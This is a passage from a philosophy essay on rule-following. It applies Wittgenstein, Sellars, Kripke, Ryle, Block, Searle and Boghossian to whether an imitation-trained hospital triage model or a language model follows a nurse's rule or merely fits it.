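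Wittgenstein opens the *Investigations* with a passage in which Augustine recalls watching adults and working out what their words stood for. Wittgenstein objects that Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a foreign country already speaking another language. A child needs training before it can understand explanations.

Engineers also use example and reward, in imitation learning and reinforcement learning. So a critic who follows Wittgenstein cannot dismiss a model just for having been trained without explanations, since every child is at first trained that way too. Valeri adds that, for Wittgenstein, a learner's nature matters as well as the training, because the same training can lead one person to bring the apple and another to eat it. People also develop a feeling, through experience and education, for when to change or abandon a rule they have learned.

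### Sellars on a rule that only the trainers know

Wilfrid Sellars gives the most exact account of how training can bring behaviour under a rule the learner does not understand. His essay "Some Reflections on Language Games", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* dates to 1954, starts from a puzzle. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, the learner must first understand the rules. But these rules are sentences about how to use words, so the learner would need a second language to understand them, and a third to learn the second.

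Sellars escapes the regress by identifying a kind of behaviour between obeying a rule and happening to conform to it, which he calls pattern-governed behaviour. When a bee dances, its movements form a pattern that guides other bees to food. The bee does not grasp the pattern or intend to produce it, but it still makes its moves because of the pattern, since natural selection favoured bees that moved in this way.

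Human trainers can deliberately shape behavior to fit a rule, as natural selection does without intent. Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, separates rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. The rule that a clock ought to strike twelve at noon gives its owner a reason to wind and adjust it, but gives the clock nothing to obey. Similarly, children ought to say "red" when they see red things, so their parents ought to encourage and correct them. As Sellars puts it, "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's." The rule helps explain what the child says, even though only the parents have it in mind.

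Sellars says that training strengthens a tendency to produce behaviour that fits the pattern and extinguishes tendencies to behave otherwise. Engineers do much the same when they train a model to lower its penalty on the triage records. The rule about oxygen can explain the model's behaviour even if the model never represents the rule, because the nurse followed it when she made the recorded choices.

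An important difference is that Sellars's trainers both know the rule and watch the learner. Parents who noticed that their daughter called only balls "red" would show her a red cup. In the triage case, the nurse knew the rule but never saw the model, and the engineers who adjusted the model may not have known why oxygen matters. Nobody was in a position to notice the shortcut and correct it with a well-chosen example. As the ambulance model shows, a model may not conform to a rule even when that rule is part of its history.

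Sellars thinks patterned behaviour continues into adulthood. An adult who sees a red apple and says "red" is still not obeying an instruction. Sellars contrasts two people who accept that all men are mortal. Jones concludes directly that no non-mortals are men. Smith reasons that he is entitled to the premise, that the premise entitles him to the conclusion, and that he may therefore state the conclusion. According to Sellars, only Jones infers the conclusion from the premise, while Smith reasons about what he is entitled to say. An experienced nurse who glances at the monitor and says "urgent" is like Jones, and not consulting a rule does not make the nurse less of an expert.

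The child changes by learning to talk about talk. At first she makes noises that sound like words, and adults call them words only "by courtesy and anticipation". Sellars counts her as a full member of the linguistic community once she can train and criticise other speakers and herself, and even propose new standards.

Language models now do many of these things. They correct people's grammar, and engineers use them to grade other models' answers. A critic who says this is only more patterned behaviour needs some further reason to treat models differently from children, because Sellars says that children's talk about words also begins as a trained repertoire.

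### Being answerable for what one says

Robert Brandom, who develops Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994), offers one. He starts from what people do when they make claims. When the nurse tells a colleague that a patient can wait, she also commits herself to other claims, such as that the patient is not in danger. If the colleague asks for her reasons, she can point to the normal oxygen reading. But if he mentions that the patient has just come out of a burning house, the reading no longer entitles her to her claim, and she has to defend it in some other way or take it back. Brandom calls this the game of giving and asking for reasons. Its players keep score by tracking what each of them is committed to and entitled to say.

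Brandom compares a speaker with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be reliable, but it does not treat its remark as a reason to think that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green. A language model will readily draw both conclusions, and will give up a claim when someone raises a good objection. If drawing the right inferences were enough, there would be a strong case for counting present models as speakers. So the argument against counting them has to rest on commitment, that is, on whether a model can be answerable for what it says or whether someone else must answer for it.

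### Whether language models take part

Fenoglio (2026) takes the most uncompromising position in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that a machine can produce sequences that fit the rules of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a place in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Fenoglio still counts conversation with a language model as communication, since people interpret the model's sentences and act on them. But only the people judge whether a sentence is correct and answer for the consequences, and the sentence has no standing until one of them takes it up. Fenoglio concludes that a model's output can be wrong without the model having made a mistake.

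Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reach a related conclusion in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, starting from the problem of how words connect to the world. They argue that language models avoid this problem by using text to which people have already given meaning, so the models' apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and norms. This plausibly explains where the ability comes from, but it does not settle what grasp of meaning the model now has, because most of what a chemistry student knows about molecules also comes from other people.

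The philosopher Reto Gubelmann takes the opposite view and argues that training on feedback brings models under norms. A model first learns to predict what people write. When people then judge its answers, and engineers adjust it to produce more of the kind those people preferred, it learns something about what it ought to write. This second stage supplies much of what the triage case lacked, because trainers who know the standard watch the model and correct it. If such correction is what brings a child's noises under the rules of English, it should presumably have some of the same effect on a model.

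Fenoglio replies that such training feeds human assessments into an optimisation procedure and leaves all the assessing to humans. A hospital thermometer illustrates what is right about this reply. Technicians check it against a standard, adjust it when it drifts and throw it away if it keeps going wrong. It is essential to medical practice, and its readings are correct or incorrect by the norms of that practice, but nobody would say that it takes part. Something can therefore be used and even corrected within a practice without participating in it. To that extent Gubelmann's argument proves too little, because it shows only that norms apply to what models produce, as they do to thermometer readings.

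But a language model, unlike a thermometer, can object to the standard applied to it. Fenoglio answers that no behaviour could show that a model takes part in the practice, because making a commitment means being part of mutual assessment, in which others can challenge and penalise you and you bear the consequences when they stop accepting your word. On this account, greater ability does not change a model's position, though the paper leaves open whether future institutions could.

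This makes the view impossible to refute by testing models, as Fenoglio intends, but it also limits what the view can show. If taking part is a matter of social position, we can infer nothing about what goes on inside a model from its lack of that position. A model could respond to oxygen for exactly the nurse's reasons even though, unlike the nurse, it has no licence to lose. Yet Fenoglio also writes that a model trained on feedback has not internalised the reasons for people's preferences, because "there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". The argument about social position does not support this claim about the model's workings.

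Groups of models raise a further difficulty for this view. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues reported in 2025 that conventions can emerge among interacting language models. If rule-following needs a community, this looks like the beginning of one. Fenoglio denies it because these conventions become norms only when humans later take them up. But human conventions became norms without approval from anyone outside the human community. A defender of the view should explain what the first human speakers had that these models lack. The best candidates are probably that they depended on one another and suffered when they misunderstood each other. Both are features of the speakers themselves, and future machines might share them.

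For a hospital, the view's clearest consequence concerns responsibility. If the triage model sends a dying patient to the waiting room, somebody else has to answer for it, because the hospital can withdraw the model but cannot hold it to account. But human oversight does not guarantee good decisions, since human communities can entrench error, as Fenoglio grants. If every nurse on the ward trusts the finger sensor and engineers train the model on the nurses' corrections, the model will probably learn to trust the sensor too. If it had also learned about carbon monoxide from medical textbooks, it might instead warn the nurses that the reading could be false. On Fenoglio's account, this warning would have no standing until a nurse took it seriously, even if it was correct and the patient needed oxygen.

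## The view that reliable skill is enough

Some philosophers hold that to grasp a rule is to have a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Likewise, a person grasps addition if she would give the sum of any two numbers, including pairs she is never asked to add. On this view, the triage model has grasped the nurse's rule if it would send every patient who might ever come in where she would, whatever its reasons and whether or not anyone could hold it to account.

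This standard requires more than a good record. The ambulance model had a perfect record but no disposition to send walk-in patients with low oxygen to urgent care, so it had not grasped her rule. The view also gives a quick answer to Kripke's sceptic. The woman's past sums fit both addition and quus, but she would say 125 if asked for 68 + 57. Kripke rejected this answer on three grounds: people's dispositions are finite, they include dispositions to make mistakes, and they determine only what a person will say, not what she should say.

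### Kripke's three objections

Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus to differ from addition only for such numbers, and nothing the person would ever say shows whether she means addition or quus.

Simon Blackburn answers that ordinary dispositions also cover endlessly many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his reply with a glass that would break if something struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, the woman's answer for huge numbers is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she uses on small ones. But using a procedure is itself following a rule, which dispositions were supposed to explain. Paul Boghossian adds that the glass would not need to change to break on Alpha Centauri,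 while the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to handle huge numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that would hardly show that she has the potential to be world champion.

David Lewis thought that something besides a person's dispositions could settle whether she means adding or "quadding". Adding large numbers continues in the same way as before, while quadding them does not, so addition is the more natural thing for her to mean. Lewis can answer Kripke's objection to simplicity by saying that naturalness helps make it a fact that she means addition. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both mathematical functions and properties such as green.

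Finitude matters much less in triage. Suppose the records allow 101 oxygen readings, 120 ages, 50 complaints and two manners of arrival, which makes 1,212,000 possible records. Engineers could run the model on all of them in an afternoon and learn everything it was disposed to do. The model might still treat two very different patients alike, because their records can be identical. A man with a migraine and a woman of the same age with carbon monoxide poisoning can both walk in with a headache and a normal oxygen reading.

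Kripke's objection about mistakes is more troublesome. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. Anyone would call this wrong. But if Smith's dispositions determine what she means by "+", she means a function that leaves out carrying, and 28 is correct. The ambulance model raises the same problem. It is wrong about the walk-in patient by the hospital's rule, but it follows the rule "urgent care for ambulance arrivals" without error.

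The usual reply is to count only what a person would do in ideal conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, even though it will not dissolve in water already saturated with salt. Jared Warren has worked out a version of this reply for arithmetic. On his account, someone means addition if she reliably gives the sum in normal situations, when she is not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired, and if the share of her answers that are wrong approaches zero as she does more sums.

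Critics reply that a clear-headed person could still mean some function like quus and be making a mistake when she gives the sum instead. To rule this out, Warren would have to add that in normal situations she means addition, which is what he set out to explain. It is also unclear how his account helps with Smith, who may be sober when she forgets to carry. Henry Jackman's more promising suggestion is to look at all of a person's dispositions together. If Smith would count out two heaps of 19 marbles, get 38 and cross out her 28, there is good reason to think she means addition.

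The gap between "will" and "should" remains. Kripke thinks that if the woman means addition, she *should* answer 125, and that what she would answer under ideal conditions doesn't establish this. Nobody thinks salt is right to dissolve, or mistaken when it doesn't. Several philosophers, including Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi, deny that meaning something by a word creates obligations of this kind. A hospital doesn't have to settle the dispute to say what the model should do, because it already knows that patients who are short of oxygen need urgent care. But it is then judging the model by a standard that doesn't come from the model's dispositions.

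### Pettit and Ginsborg on what a disposition lacks

Philip Pettit and Hannah Ginsborg both start from dispositions and add something to them. Pettit has defended such a view since *The reality of rule-following* (1990). In an early version, examples give a person an inclination to go on in a certain way, and she follows whatever rule that inclination matches under favourable conditions. Conditions are unfavourable if discounting them would help people agree in the long run about how to use a word.

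Boghossian (2005), in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, objects that appealing to favourable conditions does not solve the problem of finitude and is probably circular. People judge the shape of a large object best from a distance and its texture best from close up. We therefore need to know whether a word refers to a shape or a texture before we can say which conditions are favourable for using it, but those conditions were supposed to determine what the word meant. This objection seems right against attempts to explain meaning from scratch. It matters less to someone who already knows which rule a learner is supposed to pick up and wants to know whether the learner has done so.

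In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit compares habit to a herd of cattle. A cowboy who spends all day riding behind the herd and singing is still in control, as long as he would notice a stray and bring it back. Pettit calls this standby control. Habit might lead someone to take a pepper for a tomato, but the first bite would alert her that something was wrong, and she would then look properly at what she was eating.

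Other people can also alert someone to a possible mistake. Pettit imagines two people who use the word "tigroo" for a kind of animal and disagree about the one in front of them. If each went only by inclination, neither could be wrong, and they might leave the disagreement unresolved. But people who teach and learn from one another assume they are trying to detect the same thing. They conclude that one of them must be standing too far away or seeing badly, and they often ask others to find out which. Each therefore treats their own inclination as a fallible guide. An isolated person might come to the same attitude by noticing her own inconsistencies, as Crusoe did with his knots, but Pettit thinks this unlikely.

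Pettit says that a disposition alone, however reliable, does not amount to following a rule. A pigeon can learn to peck at triangular doors without *trying* to get triangles right, and he thinks that unthinking habit counts as rule-following only in a creature that can also take conscious control. The trained triage model looks a lot like the pigeon. When the walk-in patient collapses in the waiting room, a nurse would start to doubt how she had been sorting people, but the model would send the next such patient to wait there too.

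But checking is also an action, so a model can learn to copy it. A nurse who sees a normal reading on a patient struggling to breathe may move the sensor to another finger or call a colleague. If the records include these checks, a model can learn them along with the decisions. Someone who thinks reliable skill is enough can therefore count readiness to check and correct as part of the skill, and leave out only Pettit's demand for conscious effort.

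Ginsborg's *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) addresses the problem of "should". She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos just by listening to other people. The first time the child counts past 40, she says 42. Someone asks whether she shouldn't have said 43. She is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next, although she could not say what 40 plus 2 is and has never thought of herself as adding. Ginsborg argues that the child takes 42 to fit what came before without first having a rule in mind, and calls this "primitive normativity".

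A parrot can learn to say "green" whenever it sees something green, but Ginsborg thinks it has no sense that the word fits. On her account, a person means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to give the sum and, in giving it, to regard that answer as appropriate given how she has used the word before. This account allows for mistakes. If she forgets to carry and says that 68 + 57 is 115, she has not given the answer she is disposed to regard as appropriate.

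The obvious objection is that another child could say 43 just as confidently. Ginsborg replies that 42 is appropriate and 43 is not, and that this judgement rests on nothing more basic than our own intuition. Her reply will not satisfy the sceptic, but he would have questioned any further principle in the same way. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) argues that her solution fails, partly because it does not deal adequately with finitude and partly because she wrongly denies that speakers' understanding guides what they say.

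The complaint about guidance matters for imitation because, by Ginsborg's own account, the child's sense of fit does not explain why she says 42. Her natural way of going on from her training explains it, just as the parrot's does. So a child and a very good parrot could give the same answers from the same causes, though only the child would be following a rule. A triage model's 0.99 for urgent care measures only how strongly the model tends towards that answer, so it is not a sense of fit. A language model will produce an objection if someone suggests 43, but it may only have learned that people object at such points. Settling whether a model has a sense of fit would do little to help a hospital predict what the model will do.

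### Ryle's regress

If neither conscious effort nor a sense of fit separates the nurse from a reliable copier, the difference might be that she consults a rule before she acts. Gilbert Ryle attacked this idea, which he called the "intellectualist legend", in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His argument, applied to the nurse, goes as follows.

1. Suppose the nurse acts intelligently only if she first consults a rule and then applies it.
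2. Consulting a rule is itself something she can do intelligently or stupidly. She might think of a rule about broken wrists when the patient cannot breathe.
3. Her action will be intelligent only if she consults the rule intelligently.
4. By the supposition, she must then first consult a second rule, about which rules to consult and when.
5. She can consult the second rule intelligently or stupidly too, so she needs a third, and so on without end.
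6. She would therefore never get as far as acting. But nurses do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Boghossian gives a similar argument about intentions. Suppose someone intends to answer every email as soon as it arrives. When she notices a new email, she concludes that she must answer it now. She reaches that conclusion by using a rule of logic that takes her from "if an email arrives, answer it" and "an email has arrived" to "answer it". If following that rule also meant having an intention and working out what it required, she would need the same rule again to do the working out. Pettit, in *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, makes the point with arithmetic. Someone can multiply by consulting the definition of multiplication as repeated addition, but she then has to add, and eventually she will follow a rule for which she has no definition to consult.

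This helps the case for the imitating model. A model that never consults a rule is not inferior to the nurse for that reason, since she cannot always consult one either. Ryle describes a boy who learns chess without ever hearing the rules. The boy watches other people's moves and notices which of his own they allow, and eventually he plays correctly, although he cannot state the rules. Ryle accepts that the boy knows how to play.

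But the regress does not show that reasons are unnecessary. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson pointed out in *Knowing How* (2001) that people often act on what they know without first contemplating it. Someone who knows that a door opens inwards just pulls or pushes the right way. The nurse, too, can act on the low reading without reciting anything to herself. Ryle's argument works against the view that every decision requires an inner recital, but Arpaly does not hold that view, since her Huckleberry Finn acts for a reason he could not have put into words.

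Ryle also asks for more than dependable output. He distinguishes intelligent skill from habit, which produces the same performance again and again. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind shows skill rather than habit, because he is ready for a slip, tests footholds and learns as he goes. To find out whether a marksman hit the bull's-eye by skill or by luck, Ryle would look at his other shots, his excuses for misses and his advice to the person next to him. A model that had only reproduced the nurse's decisions would provide too little of this kind of evidence.

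### Dreyfus's experts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart went further than Ryle in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They describe five stages on the way to expertise. A beginner learning to drive follows simple rules, such as changing gear at a given speed. With practice she starts to go by the sound of the engine as well. Later she makes plans and chooses between them, and later still she sees at once what matters in a situation but has to decide what to do about it. The expert has met so many situations that she responds to each new one without deciding. If someone insists on hearing her rules, she has to fall back on the ones she used as a beginner.

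In one experiment, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own, though he must have had little attention left for working out reasons.

Even if the Dreyfus brothers are right and there are no reasons behind an expert's responses to copy, a good imitator may still miss something. The records contain only some of her responses. She is also disposed to respond in particular ways to future patients, and the records do not determine what those ways are. Hubert Dreyfus recognised this difficulty. In the 1992 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that a neural network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their sense of what was appropriate, and that this might require human needs and something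 like a human body.

Julia Annas thinks this view leaves out what makes expertise worth having. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) she contrasts a pianist with someone who drives home from work by the same route every day. Both act without deliberating, but the driver's routine stays the same, while the pianist keeps responding to the music and improving. Annas thinks that only someone who understands what she is doing can improve like this. A pupil who merely copies a great pianist picks up the mannerisms, so the teacher has to explain why she plays a passage as she does, and the pupil eventually has to be able to give such explanations too. Annas grants that people also use the word "skill" for knacks that nobody can explain, but her claim is about skills that people learn, and can teach, through reasons. Triage is surely one of these, because nurses teach it partly by explaining what low oxygen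 does to the body.

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about what they are doing while they do it, and that this doesn't make them perform worse. This appears to conflict with laboratory results such as those of Sian Beilock and colleagues, who found in 2002 that experienced footballers dribbled more slowly when they had to keep track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Montero replies that good players don't normally attend to that, so the experiment shows only that an odd and distracting task slows them down. She and Cory Evans also argue that chess players have reasons even for very quick moves, because they can say afterwards that a move protected a knight or blocked an attack.

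Kaplan's games fit this account about as well as they fit the Dreyfus brothers'. He could have seen that his knight was under attack and moved it for that reason without stopping to think. But explanations given afterwards are weaker evidence than Montero needs, because people often misreport their own reasons. Her best case is probably the expert who changes what she is doing mid-performance because of something she has just thought. Annas shows why a hospital might want more than a copier, since a nurse who can explain her decisions can train the next nurse. Explaining is a further ability, though, and a defender of reliable skill could reasonably say that a person may be very good at triage without it.

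### Reasoning learned by imitation

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) deny that reasoning differs from skills a model may learn by imitation, such as sorting patients, by requiring an understanding of how one step leads to the next. They discuss language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers often train such a model to imitate detailed human-written solutions, then improve it by reinforcement learning. The trained model can try an approach, detect an error in what it has written and start again.

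Kempt and Lavie say that such a model simulates a person thinking a problem through, and that the simulation is a kind of reasoning because it solves problems and produces new information. In their view, reasoning can be "purely behavioral". They cite a formal result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers (the type of network behind most language models) can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write out intermediate steps than when they must answer at once. They would therefore drop the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", since parrots do not learn anything from what they have just said.

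The most persuasive argument for this view compares models with people. Children learn much of their reasoning by copying others, long before they know any principles. Adults use shortcuts they could not justify, and much of what they know is know-how they never put into words. Few people reason like Aristotle or Newton, but it would be odd to deny that the rest of us reason at all.

The opposing argument that Kempt and Lavie discuss at most length comes from Felin and Holweg (2024), who hold that people reason from beliefs about what causes what, while a language model has only data. On this view, two problems with quite different causes can look alike in text, and the model will then treat them alike. Kempt and Lavie think this underrates what the models can do, but they accept much of it. They call simulated reasoning "brittle" because odd inputs easily lead to errors, a single wrong step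 can spoil everything after it, and a model without common sense can reach a wildly wrong answer by steps that look logical.

Kempt and Lavie were writing about the models of 2025, and newer ones may be much more reliable. But the admission raises the question of what they mean when they say that the models reason "without understanding". If a model fails when a familiar problem is worded in an unfamiliar way, it lacks some of the abilities on Hills's list, such as drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, and it makes sense to say that it doesn't understand. If it stopped failing in this way, and could both reach and explain its answers, it would have those abilities, and it would be hard to say what understanding it still lacked. These models also didn't learn to reason entirely by imitation. Kempt and Lavie themselves attribute the jump in ability to reinforcement learning on the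 model's own attempts.

Brittleness is awkward for the view that reliable skill is enough, because a brittle skill is not reliable. Suppose the hospital tests the ambulance model on another 1,000 patients, and once again everyone with low oxygen comes by ambulance and everyone else walks in. The model gets all of them right, so it has now matched the nurse's decisions 2,000 times. But if a patient with low oxygen walked in, the model would still send them to the waiting room.

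A defender of the view cannot require success in every possible case, because then most nurses would lack the skill, including any who had never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning. The sensible standard is the range of patients that a competent nurse could handle. Where that range ends is debatable, but it clearly includes people with low oxygen who walk in. By this standard the ambulance model never had the nurse's skill, even while its decisions matched hers for every patient.

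## The view that the inner process decides

Suppose a triage model would send every possible patient where the nurse would. Someone who thinks reliable skill is enough would have no further questions, but on the view that the inner process decides, it also matters how the model does this. It might work from the oxygen reading, or it might look each patient up in a list of all 1,212,000 possible records with the nurse's decision for each. At one bit per decision, the list would take up only about 150 kilobytes. On this view, the first model may be following the nurse's rule and the second is not, even though both would make the same decision for every patient.

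### Fitting and guiding

A planet's orbit fits Kepler's laws, but the laws don't guide the planet, which would move the same way if nobody had discovered them. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, makes this point with falling bodies. He says that behaviour "fits" a rule if the rule truly describes it, while "guiding" is a matter of cause and effect.

Quine imagines two grammars of English, one old-fashioned and full of Latin categories, the other streamlined, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one school in Denmark learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what all the boys say, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Neither guides native speakers, who learned English without a grammar book.

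Quine adds that a rule guides only someone who knows the rule and can state it. That seems too strict, since it would exclude any experienced nurse who can't put her rule into words. Noam Chomsky and his followers believed that native speakers have one particular grammar implicitly in mind, and Quine asked what evidence could show this if another grammar allows all the same sentences. He thought asking the speakers would be no use, because nobody had yet explained what the question meant. He allowed that speakers' other dispositions might help settle it, such as which inferences they accept. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a consensus that Chomsky answered these criticisms adequately, but disagrees with it.

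Quine was right to ask for evidence about which rule guides a speaker. With a network, engineers can get evidence that no linguist had in 1970, because they can look inside it and change its parts.

### Causing an action in the right way

If guiding is a matter of cause and effect, a reason someone acts on must presumably help to cause the action. Donald Davidson argued for this in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Suppose a nurse knows that a patient's oxygen is low and also that he is the hospital director's brother. Either fact could lead her to send him to urgent care, and she does, but perhaps for only one of these reasons. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, Davidson thought that only a causal account could make sense of the difference between having a reason and acting on it. On his account, the reason the nurse acted on is the one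 that caused her to send the patient to urgent care.

Davidson later saw that it is not enough for a reason to cause the action. In "Freedom to Act" (1973) he describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His wish caused him to let go, and letting go gave him what he wanted, but he didn't do it on purpose. The wish has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

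The ambulance model has a similar fault. When a patient's oxygen drops, the family calls an ambulance, and the ambulance entry makes the model choose urgent care. The low oxygen makes urgent care right. It also helps cause the model's choice, but in the wrong way, through the ambulance entry.

Engineers could expose this by changing only the oxygen reading in a record, because the model's answer would stay the same. The same kind of test would not expose the climber, because without the wish he would have kept hold of the rope. A better test might change what letting go would achieve. Suppose the climber knew that the rope was also fastened to his belt. A man trying to get rid of the weight would then reach for his belt, but an unnerved man's hands would slip anyway. This suggests that an action done for a reason has to be sensitive to whether it serves that reason, although it is hard to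 say how sensitive.

### Block's table of conversations

Davidson's climber shows that a reason can cause an action in the wrong way. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine whose inner process seems wrong even though it would answer any question correctly. He argues against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge might type. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

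The machine works as follows.

1. Programmers list every series of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The list is finite, because English has finitely many words.
2. They keep only the series in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the series that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
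4. The judge types C. The machine finds the series that begin with A, B, C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and carries on in the same way.

The machine could hold any hour-long conversation, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a good pun, one of the programmers would have thought of it. If the judge asked for 68 + 57, the machine would print 125 because somebody had stored that answer, and would not add the numbers itself.

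Block compares the machine with a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so he appears to play brilliantly although the grandmasters are playing each other.

Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because all it does is look things up, not because its answers came from people. He says in a footnote that a machine with the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident. If he is right, the fact that an imitating model got its answers from a nurse is not in itself an objection to the model. The objection would have to be to what the model does with a new patient's record.

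Block does not require machines to think as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just like us, but whose minds process information quite differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of process, looking up answers in a table, is not intelligent however good the answers are. He admits that he can't say much about what a richer process would need, but suggests it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving.

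*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows this. One might point out, for example, that the machine could not discuss this morning's news. Block's answer to that example is that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. Daniel Dennett suggested a different repair, requiring a system to reply sensibly without a table that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. Block replies that Dennett thereby concedes his point, because this is a requirement on the inner process.

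### How big the table would be

Block uses an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so there would be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

A smaller table would store only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point, but even this would soon become impossible to build. It would need 10¹⁵ replies to cover every possible first remark by the judge, 10³⁰ for every pair of remarks, and 10⁶⁰ for every series of four, which is more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. By the sixth remark it would need 10⁹⁰ replies, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

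Block says that none of this matters to his argument, because the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent. This seems right as an objection to defining intelligence that way. It also counts against the view that grasping a rule is just having the right dispositions, since a table of sums could give the right answer to every question a person could live long enough to ask. But the example gives no reason to think that any actual machine works by looking up stored answers.

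Language models are much too small to be tables of this kind. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives a figure of 340 billion parameters for PaLM 2, a model from 2023. Even a model with a trillion parameters would have only one parameter for every 1,000 possible first remarks, and one for every 10¹⁸ possible pairs of remarks. Newer models may be many times larger, but each further remark makes the table 10¹⁵ times larger. A network that replies sensibly to most of what people type must therefore use the same parameters for many different conversations.

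Millière and Buckner suggest assuming that a language model is only a giant memory unless the evidence goes against it. They reject that assumption because models can combine patterns from their training data into new text. But they also point out that networks have memorised labels that researchers assigned at random to millions of examples, where there was no principle to find. A language model may therefore answer a well-known exam question from memory and work out its answer to a new one.

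The calculation also doesn't rule out shortcuts, which take up hardly any space. The ambulance model needs only one yes-or-no entry from each record, so it is far smaller than any table, and it still doesn't follow the nurse's rule. The calculation also depends on how many different inputs there are. Nobody could store every conversation, but a network of modest size could easily have room for all 1,212,000 triage records. Block thought that a small table combined with tricks might do about as well in conversation as most people. He had in mind tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which looked for words such as "father" and gave stock replies like a psychiatrist's.

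### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle doubts that any program would be enough, even one much richer than a table. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines an English speaker in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese just by running the same program. A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head, and still not understand. Block thinks some systems in which a person shuffles symbols like this would be intelligent, as long as the causes and effects among their states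 mirrored those among ours. If Searle is right, a hospital couldn't show that a triage model understood what low oxygen means by inspecting its program. But the hospital could still find out whether the model used the oxygen reading, and Searle's argument gives no reason to expect worse decisions from a model that used it.

### Boghossian on accepting a rule

Tables and slipping hands are examples of the wrong process. Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, tries to describe the right one. He points out that the rule of answering every email at once could also cause the right action in the wrong way. A malicious scientist who accepted the rule might program someone's brain to answer every email like a zombie. The person would then reply because of a rule that only the scientist had accepted.

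The engineers who trained the triage model are in some ways like this scientist. The nurse accepted a rule about oxygen, and the engineers used her decisions to train a model that may or may not have taken up the rule. On Boghossian's account, a person who follows a rule must have accepted it in some sense, and this acceptance must both explain what the person does and "rationalise" it, which means making sense of it from the person's own point of view. The rule need not be a good one. A gambler who bets on black after a long run of reds may be following the rule that a run is bound to end, and the bet makes sense given that he accepts that rule.

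Boghossian also describes a weaker kind of rule-following, which a calculator can do. A calculator's programming explains why it gives correct sums, but addition is not its *reason* for giving them, because it doesn't act for reasons. Unlike the model with the stored list, a triage model that worked from the oxygen reading might follow the nurse's rule in this weaker sense, which would be enough for many of a hospital's purposes.

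Crispin Wright held that a person accepts a rule by forming an intention to keep to a certain pattern and acting on that intention. Boghossian once found this convincing but now rejects it. One problem is that people usually know what they intend, yet they can't say which moral rules they follow, or even whether those rules are more like Kant's or a utilitarian's. He thinks unspoken intentions might solve this problem. His more serious objection is that a regress much like Ryle's begins when someone has to infer what an intention requires.

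He sets out the difficulty as five claims that cannot all be true.

1. People can follow rules.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to have an intention, or some similar mental state, that has the rule as its content.
4. To act on such a state, one must infer what the rule requires in the present case.
5. To infer is to follow a rule.

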